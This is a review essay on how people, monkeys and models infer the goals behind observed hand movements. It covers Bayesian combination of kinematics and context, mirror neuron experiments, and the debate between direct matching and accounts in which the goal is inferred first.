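# Inferring Other Agents' Goals from Context and from Observed Action

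## One movement, several possible goals

Goal inference means working out what another agent is trying to do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, and engineers would like machines to do it too. It is difficult because a movement seldom has only one possible purpose. Someone who grasps a cup may be about to drink or may be clearing the table, and the two actions can look much the same until the cup leaves the table.

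Researchers disagree about how an observer infers the goal of a hand movement. According to the direct matching hypothesis, seeing a grasp activates the observer's own motor programme for grasping, which lets the observer recognise the goal. This hypothesis grew out of the discovery, in the early 1990s, of mirror neurons, cells in the monkey brain that are active both when the animal performs an act and when it sees another perform it. On the rival view, the observer first infers the goal, largely from context (the state of the table, say), and the motor system then generates a movement that would fit it. Neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem but use different terms, so some definitions are needed first.

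### Goals, kinematics and context

The immediate goal of an act is what the act itself achieves, such as getting hold of a cup. The further goal is what the act is for, such as drinking or clearing the table. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) call immediate goals "basic intentions" and further goals "superordinate intentions". In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, a brain-imaging study of people watching a hand take a teacup, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) reserve the word "intention" for the "why" of an act. Without qualification, "intention" usually means the further goal.

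Immediate goals are comparatively easy to see. Chambon and colleagues point out that when a simple act succeeds, one motor act corresponds to one basic intention, so anyone who sees the hand take the cup has seen the immediate goal. Nearly all of the disagreement is about further goals, where different series of acts can serve the same goal and the same series can serve different ones.

Kinematics is the measurable form of a movement. *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) lists the usual measures for a reach towards an object: wrist speed, when it peaks, grip aperture (the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger) and when the grip is widest. Infra-red cameras record these by tracking reflective markers on the hand.

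Context is everything an observer uses other than the movement, and it comes in three kinds. The most familiar is the scene. A full teapot and untouched biscuits suggest that someone is about to drink, while crumbs and an empty pot suggest that they are about to clear up. In *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding before and beyond the Unfolding of Movement*, Bianco, Finisguerra and Urgesi (2024) describe a person reaching for the handle of a half-open door. The reach may be the same whether the person means to open the door or shut it, but noise outside makes shutting more likely and a hot room makes opening more likely. The scene also includes what the agent says. In *I See What You Say*, Hudson et al. (2015) describe someone who reaches for a mug and says either "I'm thirsty!" or "The mug isn't safe here". What a listener expects to happen next is quite different depending on the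 remark.

Constraints are limits on what the agent can do, such as a wall across the path, a bottle between the hand and the cup, or a cup handle that faces the wrong way. Past behaviour is what the agent has done before. For example, a waiter who has cleared six tables is probably clearing the seventh. In *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026) had pairs of people play 300 games of rock-paper-scissors and modelled context as the sequence of earlier moves and results.

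Information from the scene can overlap with knowledge of what someone usually does. Bianco and colleagues showed participants a child reaching for a glass, either to drink from it or to offer it to another child. When the tablecloth was one particular colour, the child reached to drink 80% of the time. The tablecloth was part of the scene, but participants had to watch the child's usual behaviour to learn what its colour indicated.

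### The inference as a calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how movement and context combine. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, apply it to goals. With "movement" for their "actions" and "context" for their "environment", the formula is:

P(goal | movement, context) ∝ P(movement | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

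The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal once the observer has seen both the movement and its context. P(goal | context) is the prior, the probability of that goal before the agent moves. P(movement | goal, context) is the likelihood, the probability of the movement if the agent had that goal in that context. The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

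With only two candidate goals, odds are easier to work with. The odds after seeing the movement equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the movement under one goal divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose that drinking is four times as likely as clearing at a table laid for tea, and that the odds are reversed at a messy table. Before the hand moves, the probability of drinking is 80% at the laid table and 20% at the messy one. If people who want to drink and people who want to clear would use the observed grip equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the grip is instead 1.5 times as likely from someone about to drink, the odds of drinking rise from 4:1 to 6:1 at the laid table and from 1:4 to 1.5:4 at the messy one.

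| Table | Odds of drinking before the movement | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the movement | Probability of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid | 4 to 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Laid | 4 to 1 | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Messy | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Messy | 1 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |

Two observers read the same grip equally well, yet one ends up fairly sure the goal is drinking and the other fairly sure it is clearing. For drinking to become the more likely goal at the messy table, the movement would need a likelihood ratio above 4. Several weak cues could together exceed that, since their ratios multiply. Four cues worth 1.5 each come to about 5, which puts drinking at 56%. This holds only if the cues are independent once the goal is fixed. The parts of a single reach may well not be, and an observer who treated them as independent would then count some of the evidence twice.

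An old argument against direct matching concerns the rows with a ratio of 1. Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod argued that if two intentions would produce the same action, a mirror system driven only by visual input cannot pick the right one. *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, a review of the recordings, endorses this point. The logic is sound, but Ansuini and colleagues deny that different intentions generally produce the same action. They describe an early experiment in which participants grasped a disk either to fit it carefully into place or to throw it. Although the object and the immediate goal were the same, participants' hands spent longer slowing down when they meant to fit the disk. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far the ratio is from 1 for ordinary actions, which researchers can measure.

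Some stretches of behaviour are equally, or almost equally, likely under two different goals. Baker and colleagues had people watch a dot travel through a maze towards one of three marked goals. While the dot's path was essentially the shortest route to two of them, people rated those two about equally likely. Once the dot had passed an obstacle and turned towards one, people settled on that goal.

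The prior also determines which goals an observer can infer. An observer who considers only drinking and clearing gives zero probability to moving the mug somewhere safe. Updating multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the observed movement, so the probability stays at zero however distinctive the movement is. Many experiments offer participants exactly two answers, which makes the task much easier than inferring goals in a real kitchen.

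### Context enters twice

Context affects both terms on the right of the formula. It changes the prior, or how likely each goal is before any movement is observed, as well as what movement each goal would produce.

Iacoboni and colleagues note that people more often take a cup by its handle to drink and by its body to clear it away. In their own video clips, however, the grip was a poor clue to the goal because it depended on the cup's position. The hand always took the handle when the handle was on its side of the cup, and otherwise took the body.

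In an invented example, when a cup's handle faces the hand, 60% of drinkers and 40% of clearers take it, which gives the ratio of 1.5 in the table. When the cup is turned round, 94% of drinkers and 99% of clearers take the body instead. Seeing someone do so at the laid table leaves the probability of drinking almost unchanged, at 79%. The other 6% of drinkers and 1% of clearers twist the wrist to reach the far handle. That ratio of 6 makes drinking more likely than clearing even at the messy table, with a probability of 60%. A constraint can therefore make a movement almost uninformative about the agent's goal if the agent goes along with it, or much more informative if the agent takes trouble to get round it.

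Past behaviour also matters in both places. If a friend picks up every cup by its body, whatever they plan to do with it, their grip gives no evidence of their goal, but only someone who knows the friend can tell.

Observers seem to take constraints into account when they predict a movement. In *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception* (McDonough and Bach, 2023), participants watched an actor reach for an object, sometimes with an obstacle in between. The hand vanished partway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen the index finger. When the reach was straight, they placed the finger higher if there was an obstacle to clear, as if they had partly seen the arched reach that the obstacle called for. The goal was the same with and without the obstacle, but the obstacle changed which movement would have been a sensible way to reach it.

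This makes experiments harder to interpret. If judgements change when a researcher rearranges the objects on the table, the new arrangement may have changed the prior, how strongly the grip favours one goal over another, or both. To isolate the effect of the prior, the researcher needs a movement whose likelihood ratio is the same in both scenes.

Bayes' rule also does not specify where the likelihoods come from. An observer could learn them by watching many people take many cups. Baker and colleagues derive them by assuming that agents take roughly the most efficient route to what they want, which allows predictions about situations nobody has seen before. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, propose that people use their own motor system to model how they would perform the act themselves. Bayes' rule is therefore compatible with a role for mirror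 neurons, which could supply the likelihoods.

### Information, use and order

Much of the literature does not clearly separate three questions that need separate answers: how much information about the goal the movement contains, how much of that information an observer uses, and in what order a brain or computer model carries out the steps of inferring the goal.

The information a movement contains about its goal is called encoding. Researchers measure it without observers by training a statistical classifier on measurements of many movements and checking how often it picks the right goal. Using only the players' wrist movements, Keck and colleagues could identify the coming throw of rock, paper or scissors 47.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A classifier can miss information that a better one would find, so such figures are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound.

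Readout is the information an observer extracts from a movement, and it may not match the information available. Ansuini and colleagues hold that intentions are visible in movement, but they also say that information can be available without anyone being able to perceive it. In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, people judging whether a hand reached for a bottle to pour or to drink extracted most but not all of the available information. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* describes an earlier experiment in which observers could not tell pouring from drinking across a whole set of grasps, although measurements showed that the grasps differed. Such a failure is evidence about the observers and does not show that the movements were ambiguous.

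Readout is also hard to measure when people are doing something other than answering questions. Keck and colleagues counted how often a player chose the throw that would beat the one revealed by the opponent's wrist, and found that players did so 39.2% of the time. They call this "likely readout" because the measure is indirect, since a player may choose the right throw after seeing the wrist or after remembering the last three games.

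Order is the hardest of the three to determine, and Bayes' rule doesn't help, because multiplication gives the same product either way round. An observer could start from the laid table and then consider the grip, or start from the grip and then consider the table, and would arrive at 86% in both cases. Judgements that follow the formula perfectly would therefore be consistent with either order.

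The accounts differ a great deal. Under direct matching, processing runs from the seen movement to the observer's motor programme and then to the goal. Press and colleagues describe predictive coding, in which processing runs in nearly the reverse order. For example, someone in the street might raise a hand to hail a taxi or to swat a wasp. Seeing a taxi makes the first intention more likely. The brain uses that intention to predict certain intermediate goals, and uses those to predict a certain arm movement. It then compares the predicted movement with the one it sees and passes any mismatch back up to correct its guess about the intention.

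Ansuini and colleagues suggest that observers may rely on context before a movement begins and give priority to the movement as it unfolds. Bianco and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea, that context matters only while the movement is ambiguous. They showed participants short segments of a child's reach, from the moment when the child sat still to the completed grasp. Even for the last segment, when the movement should no longer have been ambiguous, participants did better when the grasp appeared with its usual colour. *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information* reports the same lasting influence of context for reaches to eat and reaches to move an object. These results count against a complete switch from context to movement, but they don't show which brain processes combine the two.

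People may not keep the two terms separate. Koul, Soriano and colleagues (2019), in *The kinematics that you do not expect*, told participants before each reach for a bottle that drinking, or pouring, was 80% likely, the same 4-to-1 odds as at the laid table. In the model that best fitted the answers, this expectation biased participants towards the likelier intention from the start, as a prior should. It also made them accumulate evidence from the movement faster when the movement was the one they expected. McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations*, found an effect on perceptual reports as well. Their participants heard an agent say "I'm really hungry!" and then watched a hand set off towards a doughnut or a hammer and disappear on the way. They reported that the hand had disappeared closer to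 the object that suited the remark than it actually had. The context had already shifted where these observers saw the hand, so what they saw of the movement was not evidence independent of the context.

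## Mirror neurons and goals read from movement, 1992 to 2005

The direct matching hypothesis came from a laboratory at the University of Parma, where Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues were recording from single neurons in macaque area F5, a part of the premotor cortex that helps control the hand and mouth. Neurons there tend to fire according to what a movement achieves, whichever muscles produce it. Rozzi and Coudé (2015) explain in *Grasping actions and social interaction* that a typical F5 neuron fires when the monkey closes its fingers to grasp something, but not when it makes similar finger movements to scratch. The same neuron may fire whichever hand the monkey uses, or when the monkey takes the object in its mouth.

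Rozzi and Coudé distinguish motor acts, such as grasping an object, from actions. An action is a series of motor acts with an overall purpose, such as reaching for a fruit, grasping it and bringing it to the mouth to eat. A motor act therefore has an immediate goal, while an action has a further one. The first experiments on mirror neurons concerned only motor acts.

### Neurons that respond to acts done and seen

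In *Understanding motor events*, di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues (1992) reported that many F5 neurons also fired when the monkey merely watched an experimenter's hand movements. These movements included placing food on a table, picking it up and taking it from another person. In *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) recorded from 532 F5 neurons in two monkeys and identified 92 as mirror neurons. More than half of the 92 responded to the sight of only one kind of act, most often grasping.

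A hand or mouth had to act on an object to activate these neurons. Food on a tray had no effect, and pliers closing on the food had little or none. One neuron fired strongly when the experimenter picked up a piece of food between finger and thumb, but did not fire when the experimenter made the same movement without the food. So even in these early experiments, the form of a hand movement was not enough to activate a mirror neuron.

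Gallese and colleagues also compared the acts each neuron fired for when the monkey watched with those it fired for when the monkey acted. In 29 of the 92 neurons, the acts matched even in how the hand performed them. One of these fired when the monkey dug food out of a hole with its index finger and when it watched the experimenter do so, but not when the monkey picked food up between finger and thumb. The match was looser in another 56, most of which fired for one act when the monkey performed it but for two or more when the monkey watched. The other seven showed no clear match. Because a neuron that fires for several observed acts doesn't identify which one the monkey is watching, F5 must use the pattern across many neurons if it identifies acts by matching.

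The group tested several simpler explanations. The monkey might have been making tiny movements while it watched, but electrodes over its hand and mouth muscles picked up no activity, and none of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex fired. The mirror neurons might have fired during the monkey's own grasps only because it could see its hand, but all 14 that the group tested in the dark still fired.

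The neurons might also have fired because the monkey was preparing to grasp the food. Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) reject this idea in *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions*. In their recordings, mirror neurons stopped firing as the food moved towards the monkey, when preparation should have increased, and fired again when the monkey took it. They also restrained one monkey's hands and gave it no food, and a mirror neuron still fired when that monkey watched another one grasp.

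### The direct matching hypothesis

Gallese et al. and Rizzolatti et al. use the same argument to explain how these neurons support the recognition of goals. An animal can usually predict the consequences of its own acts. The motor activity that produces an act becomes associated with those consequences, so a particular pattern of firing comes to represent, for instance, grasping an object. When the animal sees another individual perform the act, it recognises the act because a similar pattern occurs to the one it produces when acting itself.

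They use "understanding" in a modest sense. An animal understands an act if it can recognise that another individual is performing it, distinguish it from other acts and use that information to behave appropriately. This covers the immediate goal. A neuron that fires for grasping and not for placing helps to distinguish those two acts, but its firing doesn't indicate why the individual is grasping.

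A monkey could also recognise a grasp by vision alone. The superior temporal sulcus, a region further back in the brain, contains neurons that respond to much the same interactions between hands and objects. The main difference Gallese and colleagues found is that only F5 has neurons that also fire during the monkey's own movements. They suggest that the superior temporal sulcus might supply an initial description of the act, which F5 then matches to acts the monkey can perform. But their recordings fit equally well with the monkey recognising the act before F5 responds. To show that recognition depends on F5, someone would have to disrupt F5 and find that the monkey recognised acts less well.

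### A grasp behind a screen

If mirror neurons represent the act itself, they should still respond when the monkey knows what is happening but cannot see all of it. Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) tested this in *I Know What You Are Doing*. An experimenter stood behind a metal frame about two metres from the monkey, reached for an object, grasped it and held it. In some trials an opaque screen covered half the frame, so the hand disappeared before it reached the object. In others the experimenter made the same movements with no object, either in full view or with the screen in place.

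They tested 37 mirror neurons in all the conditions, and 19 responded to the hidden grasp. Of those 19, seven responded about as strongly as they did when the grasp was in full view, nine responded more weakly, one responded more strongly, and two changed the timing of their response. When the experimenter repeated the hidden reach with no object behind the screen, the neurons did not respond. The visible scene was the same in both cases, so the monkey had to rely on memory to know whether an object was there.

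Umiltà and colleagues tracked the experimenter's finger and thumb and found no systematic difference between reaches with an object and reaches without one, so the movement did not reveal whether an object was present. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between a real and a mimed grasp was close to 1. The neurons' responses varied with the context (the remembered object) while the kinematics stayed nearly the same.

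The movement still mattered, because the neurons fired in time with it and not from the moment the monkey saw the object. One neuron fired when the hand went behind the screen to grasp something, but hardly at all when the hand carried an object there and put it down. Umiltà and colleagues conclude that the premotor cortex can represent an act when the monkey sees only part of it, and that this supports the idea that mirror neurons are a basis for recognising actions. The result does show that these neurons are not simply reacting to the sight of a hand closing on food. It is weaker evidence that the goal comes from the movement, since the monkey had to remember that there was something to grasp.

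The other 18 neurons did not respond to the hidden grasp. Umiltà and colleagues think these neurons most likely lack the inputs needed to fill in the missing part.

### Grasping to eat and grasping to place

In *Parietal Lobe*, Fogassi, Ferrari and colleagues (2005) studied goals beyond the immediate motor act. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, which is connected to the premotor cortex and, like it, contains mirror neurons. Two monkeys performed two actions that began with the same motor act, a grasp. In one, the monkey grasped a piece of food and ate it. In the other, it placed the grasped object in a container and then received a reward.

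All 165 neurons in this part of the experiment were active when the monkey grasped. In 106 of them (64%), the strength of firing during the grasp depended on what the monkey was going to do next. Of these, 77 fired more strongly when the monkey was going to eat and 29 when it was going to place what it had grasped. If these neurons represented only the immediate goal, they should have fired equally in both cases.

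The two actions differed in more than their purpose, so Fogassi and colleagues ran three controls on the monkey's own movements. In one, the monkeys grasped identical food in both actions, and the researchers got them to give it up by offering something they liked better. All 28 neurons tested this way kept their preference. In another, the researchers checked the effect of grip force with a device that held the object with two different strengths, and 12 neurons again kept their preference.

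Fogassi and colleagues also tested whether wrist speed could explain why some neurons fired more for eating and others for placing. The monkeys' wrists reached a peak of 68.4 centimetres per second when they were going to eat, but only 62.8 when they were going to place. The researchers then moved the container next to the monkey's mouth, so that placing required the same bend of the arm as eating. The peak speed for placing rose to 74.8, faster than in reaches to eat. If speed had been responsible, the neurons that fired more for eating should have fired strongly in this condition. All 14 of those tested fired less than they did for eating, and the four neurons that fired more for placing still did so.

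Fogassi and colleagues then had an experimenter perform the two actions while the monkey watched. Of 41 mirror neurons, 31 (76%) responded to the grasp differently depending on whether the experimenter went on to eat or to place. Again, more neurons preferred eating (23) than placing (eight). The researchers also examined 19 neurons that had a clear preference when the monkey itself acted. In 16 of them, the preference was the same when the monkey watched. The proportions among all 41 neurons suggest that only about nine would have matched if the two preferences were unrelated. The neurons that help to organise a monkey's own eating or placing therefore seem to distinguish the same goals in others.

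The harder question is how the monkey knew what the experimenter was going to do. Only one of the three controls applied to the experimenter's movements:

| Possible explanation | Control for the monkey's grasps | Control for the experimenter's grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object | Same food in both actions (28 neurons) | Same food in both actions (20 neurons) |
| Wrist speed | Container near the mouth (18 neurons) | None in the article |
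| Grip force | Object held with two strengths (12 neurons) | None in the article |

When the object was the same, two clues to the experimenter's goal remained. One was that the experimenter, like the monkeys, might have reached a little differently to eat the object than to place it. The article gives the speed of the monkeys' wrists but no comparable figures for the experimenter's, so such a difference could have contributed to the neurons' preferences.

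The other clue was the container, which was present when the experimenter was going to place and absent when the experimenter was going to eat. Fogassi and colleagues acknowledge that this "clearly indicated" which action was coming. A monkey that has seen the container needs no information from the hand, since its prior for placing is already close to 1.

Fogassi and colleagues stress that the neurons distinguished the two actions during the grasp, before the hand moved toward the mouth or the container. Information about the further goal had therefore reached neurons with motor functions by then, but it may not have come from the grasp, because the container had been in view from the start.

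### Chains of motor acts

Fogassi and colleagues suggest that having separate grasping neurons for eating and placing makes actions fluent, even though one set could serve for every action that includes a grasp. They propose that neurons for successive motor acts form chains, in which each act makes the next easier to start. The grasping neurons in the eating chain would prepare the neurons that bring the hand to the mouth, while those in the placing chain would prepare the neurons that move it towards the container.

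They offer some anatomical support. Many neurons in the same region respond when someone else bends the monkey's forearm, and these often also respond to a touch on the mouth. Such neurons could help the mouth open while the hand is still bringing the food.

For observed actions, the proposal extends direct matching from motor acts to whole actions. Seeing a grasp activates a chain in the observer's brain. The chain includes the acts that usually follow, so the observer represents what the other individual will probably do next, and in that sense reads the intention.

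But a grasp belongs to both chains, so something has to select one of them. Fogassi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since the observer sees only a hand grasping food or an object. They suggest that the context of the action and the type of object could decide between the chains. Both count as context under the definitions used so far. They leave the details of the selection to other research, but note that the region is connected to areas that process biological movement and the identity of objects.

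Their recordings give some idea of how clues combine. Of the 20 neurons in the observation control, eight preferred eating but also fired more when the experimenter placed food than when the experimenter placed a solid object. Fogassi and colleagues interpret this as food slightly activating the eating chain even though the container indicated that the experimenter would place the food. In a few other neurons, the response to placing food faded as the experimenter repeated the action. The monkey may have been learning from the experimenter's past behaviour that this food was not for eating.

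Context can matter even when the monkey itself is acting. *Neurophysiological bases underlying the organization of intentional actions* (Bonini, Ferrari and Fogassi, 2013) describes a later task in which the monkey had to open a container to get an item, then ate the item or placed it in another container. If the monkey had seen what was inside, some parietal neurons already showed a preference for eating or placing while it was opening the container. If it had not, the neurons still fired but showed no preference until the monkey grasped the item. Bonini and colleagues think both chains were probably active until the monkey could see which action to perform.

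### Drinking or clearing up

In the same year, Iacoboni and colleagues asked a similar question about people. They put 23 volunteers in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and showed them three kinds of clip. Action clips showed a hand grasping a cup against an empty background. Context clips showed a table just before or just after tea, with no hand. Intention clips showed the hand grasping the cup in one of these two settings. *Predicting the Future* (2005), a synopsis published with the study, describes the table after tea as having an empty mug, an overturned cream pitcher and a crumpled napkin.

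If the human mirror system represents only the motor act, its response to a grasp should change little when the scene includes a tea table. Iacoboni and colleagues looked for brain areas that responded more strongly to intention clips than to either action clips or context clips. They found one in the right inferior frontal cortex, where earlier studies had found activity both when people performed acts and when they watched them.

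A grasp in a furnished scene gives the viewer more to see than the grasp or the scene alone, so a stronger response to it might have nothing to do with intention. F5 also contains canonical neurons, which fire at the sight of objects the monkey could grasp, and human equivalents might have added to the signal. To meet these objections, Iacoboni and colleagues compared the two intention clips with each other. The area responded more strongly when the scene suggested drinking than when it suggested clearing up (p < 0.003). The corresponding context clips, which showed no hand, produced no reliable difference (p > 0.19). But the researchers report these two results separately and do not say whether the first difference was significantly larger than the second, as it would have to be to support their argument.

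The grips cannot explain the result, since each intention clip contained equal numbers of handle grips and whole-hand grips. Anything the participants' brains represented about the further goal must have come from what was on the table. This is good experimental design, but it limits what the study can show about movement.

Iacoboni and colleagues also tested whether the response was automatic. They told 11 participants simply to watch the clips, and told the other 12 to attend to the objects and grips and work out the intention from the context. The right frontal area responded similarly in both groups, which suggests that deliberate effort makes little difference to it. But when the researchers questioned participants afterwards, everyone associated the clips with the right intentions. If both groups had worked out the intentions while watching, the similar responses could have come after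 an inference made elsewhere in the brain.

The stronger response to drinking also needs explaining, because an area that represents both intentions has no obvious reason to respond more to one. Iacoboni and colleagues suggest that drinking is a more practised and more basic action, and so has a larger chain of neurons. That is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result, and the scanner cannot distinguish one chain of neurons from another. The participants also did not grasp anything in the scanner, so the claim that mirror neurons produced the signal rests on the area's location.

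A neuron that fires both when the observer grasps something and when the observer sees someone else grasp it would respond equally in both scenes. Iacoboni and colleagues therefore propose that "logically related" neurons were also active. These fire when the observer sees one act, such as grasping, and when the observer performs a different act that tends to follow it, such as bringing something to the mouth. Di Pellegrino and colleagues had found neurons like this in F5 in 1992. According to the philosopher Luca Barlassina, Jacob took them to refute the view that mirror neurons replicate what is going on in the agent's brain.

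Iacoboni and colleagues propose that the observer's brain activates the acts that usually follow a grasp in that setting. The observer infers the immediate goal from seeing the hand, and the state of the table determines which chain of acts the brain activates next.

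## The case that goals are inferred before the motor system responds, 2005 to 2014

In 2005, the year Fogassi's and Iacoboni's groups published their experiments, the philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod criticized the idea behind such work in *The motor theory of social cognition*. They argued that motor simulation, in which an observer internally rehearses a movement without making it, is neither sufficient nor necessary for working out what someone else has in mind. Other critics went further and proposed that the observer infers the goal before the motor system responds, the reverse of the order in direct matching.

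### Two intentions, one movement

Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, retells the thought experiment central to the argument. Dr Jekyll, a renowned surgeon, removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. The same man, as the sadist Mr Hyde, makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who cannot move but can feel everything. An observer who rehearses how he grasps and applies the scalpel arrives at the same motor command both times, and so cannot tell whether he means to heal or to hurt.

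Jacob distinguishes a motor intention, such as the intention to press a switch with the right index finger, from the prior intention, or further goal, that it serves. The same press turns a light on or off, depending on whether the light is already on. Similarly, if Jill points at her watch during a party, she may be telling Bill that she wants to leave or that the watch is wrong. Rehearsing her movement might reveal her motor intention, but several prior intentions are compatible with it.

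The argument depends on the movements being the same. This is plausible for the light switch, since the same press can turn a light on or off, but less obvious for the scalpel. A surgeon who wants the wound to heal has reasons to be careful that a sadist lacks, and might well move differently. People grasp a disk differently, for example, when they intend to fit it into place than when they intend to throw it. A sensitive enough observer could use such a difference to identify the goal. The thought experiment therefore refutes the claim that copying a movement is always enough to identify the goal, but it can't show how often copying fails.

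The argument also counts against purely visual theories, because if Jekyll and Hyde move identically, a visual analysis of the movement alone will fail too. Checking whether the patient is anaesthetised would help, but that is information about context. A motor system that received this information could respond differently to the two men, so the argument does not settle whether the motor system has a part in the inference.

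Jacob and Jeannerod argue that simulation is not necessary either, citing animations of circles and triangles. Adults readily describe these shapes as chasing, cornering or comforting each other, although people have no motor programmes for moving as the shapes do.

### Eating an apple

Csibra (2007), in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, offers an alternative to direct matching called action reconstruction. It starts from the fact that actions have levels. To eat an apple, a person might grasp it and bring it to the mouth. Grasping it requires a certain approach of the hand and a certain grip, and so on down to individual muscles. The person could instead move the mouth to the apple, or pick the apple up with a fork.

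Someone who watches a friend eat an apple held in the whole hand might then eat one held between finger and thumb. They have copied lifting the apple by hand but used their own grip. Csibra argues that all imitators supply their own details below some level, because no two bodies are the same, and that this also applies when the motor system copies an action covertly. The brain has to describe the observed action at some level, and the observer's motor system fills in the details below it.

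Direct matching and action reconstruction differ on the level at which the description of an action is translated into motor code, and on the direction in which activity then spreads. Under direct matching, seeing the hand close activates the matching motor command at the bottom level, and activity spreads up to the goals that such a command usually serves. Under action reconstruction, other parts of the brain first interpret the action as far as they can, perhaps as eating an apple. That goal enters the motor system near the top, and activity spreads down until it specifies a movement that would achieve the goal.

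According to Csibra, the motor system responds even when the observer already knows the goal because the response helps the observer predict how the action will unfold. An observer who knows that a friend is about to eat an apple doesn't yet know where the friend's hand will be in half a second, but can use their own motor system to predict this. Such predictions would help people hand things to each other, intervene in time, and notice when they have guessed the wrong goal.

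In one experiment that Csibra cites, people watched a wrist bend and straighten once a second. The reflexes in their own wrist muscles strengthened and weakened at the same rate, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of the wrist they were watching. This is good evidence that the motor system anticipates observed movement, but it isn't evidence about goals, because the steady rhythm alone made the movement predictable.

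Jacob reaches a similar view from the theory of motor control, which distinguishes two kinds of calculation. A forward model predicts what the agent will see and feel as a result of a motor command. An inverse model finds a command that would achieve a given goal. When people act, their brains keep a copy of the command, which they can feed into a forward model. Observers have no copy of someone else's command, but if they have already inferred the goal, for example from where the agent is looking, they can feed that into an inverse model. Jacob proposes that mirror neurons do this, which would mean they have the same function in the agent and the observer, namely finding a command that suits an intention.

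### Predictions that differ

If the observed movement drives the observer's motor response, the response should occur whenever the movement does and match its form. If an inferred goal drives the response, it may be absent when the movement has no apparent goal, differ in form from the movement, or occur even when the observer could not make the movement. Csibra compares these predictions with published results.

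| What the observer sees | Direct matching | Action reconstruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mimed grasp with no object | Response | No response | Monkey mirror neurons do not respond |
| A grasp performed in one particular way | Response only in neurons for that way of grasping | Response also in neurons for other ways of achieving the goal | About 60% of mirror neurons match only loosely |
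| A tool the monkey cannot use | No response | Response in neurons for the monkey's own way of achieving the goal | Some neurons respond after two months of watching |
| A finger bending impossibly far sideways | No response | An attempt to approximate the final position | Human premotor cortex responds as much as to a possible movement |

The most striking evidence comes from the tool experiment, in which experimenters spent two months picking up food with sticks in front of monkeys that never learned to do so themselves. One monkey did not try to use a stick to reach food outside its cage. Yet some neurons that fired when the monkeys grasped food by hand began to fire when they saw the stick pick it up. *The tuning-fork model of human social cognition* (Jacob, 2009) describes a neuron that responded more weakly to a human hand holding food than to a tool holding it. The monkeys could make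 the movements of a mimed grasp but not those of the tools, so being able to make a movement is neither sufficient nor necessary for a response.

Other results fit both accounts. Watching a simple finger movement makes it easier to perform the same one, as direct matching predicts. Action reconstruction also predicts a low-level response here, because the movement has no further goal to infer. The mirror neurons that match an act down to the grip, between 19% and 41% in different studies, also fit both accounts, because a motor system that reconstructs an ordinary grasp will usually arrive at an ordinary grip.

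*Mirror Neuron Forum* (Gallese, Gernsbacher and colleagues, 2011), a published debate, sets out the replies to such objections. Vittorio Gallese, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, argued that the neurons match goals with goals and that this matching goes beyond the details of movement. He cited an experiment in which people watched someone grasp things with ordinary pliers, which grip when the hand closes, or with reverse pliers, which grip when it opens. The observers' own hand muscles responded similarly to both kinds of grasp.

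This version of direct matching fits the results in the table much better. But Gregory Hickok, another participant, asked what makes such goals motor if they don't depend on particular movements. His earlier article, *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* (2009), lists ways to fill a glass with water that have no motor programme in common, such as turning on a tap, leaving the glass out in the rain and telling someone else to fill it. Gallese's version also needs some process that identifies the goal of an observed movement before the matching can take place, and Csibra claims that this process lies outside the motor system.

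Marco Iacoboni replied to Csibra that if the motor system responds only after the observer has recognised the action, neurons with visual functions should fire before neurons with motor functions. According to Iacoboni, recordings from monkeys and people show that they fire at the same time. This would be a serious problem for Csibra if observers could infer a goal only once the movement began. But in Fogassi's experiment, the monkey could tell from the container what would happen before the experimenter moved. Its motor system could have received the goal in advance, so the timing of responses to the movement does not show whether the goal inference or the motor response came first.

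Csibra also uses that experiment to pose a dilemma, based on a remark by Jeannerod. If the neurons responded to small differences between the experimenter's grasps, they were copying the movement, and nothing shows that the monkeys understood the intention. If they responded to the container, the monkeys may have understood the intention, but not by copying the movement.

The second half of the dilemma is hard to refute, but the first half is weaker, because a difference between the grasps would have been evidence about the further goal. If that difference made neurons respond to grasping for eating rather than for placing, they would have been extracting the goal from the movement, as direct matching requires.

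Jacob also notes that participants in the human study identified clearing up as easily as drinking, even though the frontal response to drinking was stronger. If that area were the source of their understanding, he argues, it should have responded equally strongly to both.

### Patients who understand but cannot act

If people and monkeys use the motor system to understand actions, damaging it should impair their understanding. Hickok notes that researchers had disrupted F5 in monkeys and impaired their grasping, but had never reported that the monkeys became worse at recognising actions. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero had argued that such a test is not feasible, because mirror neurons are present on both sides of the brain and in the parietal lobe as well as F5, and destroying them all would cause more general problems. Hickok replies that if disrupting F5 is enough to impair action, it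 should also be enough to impair understanding.

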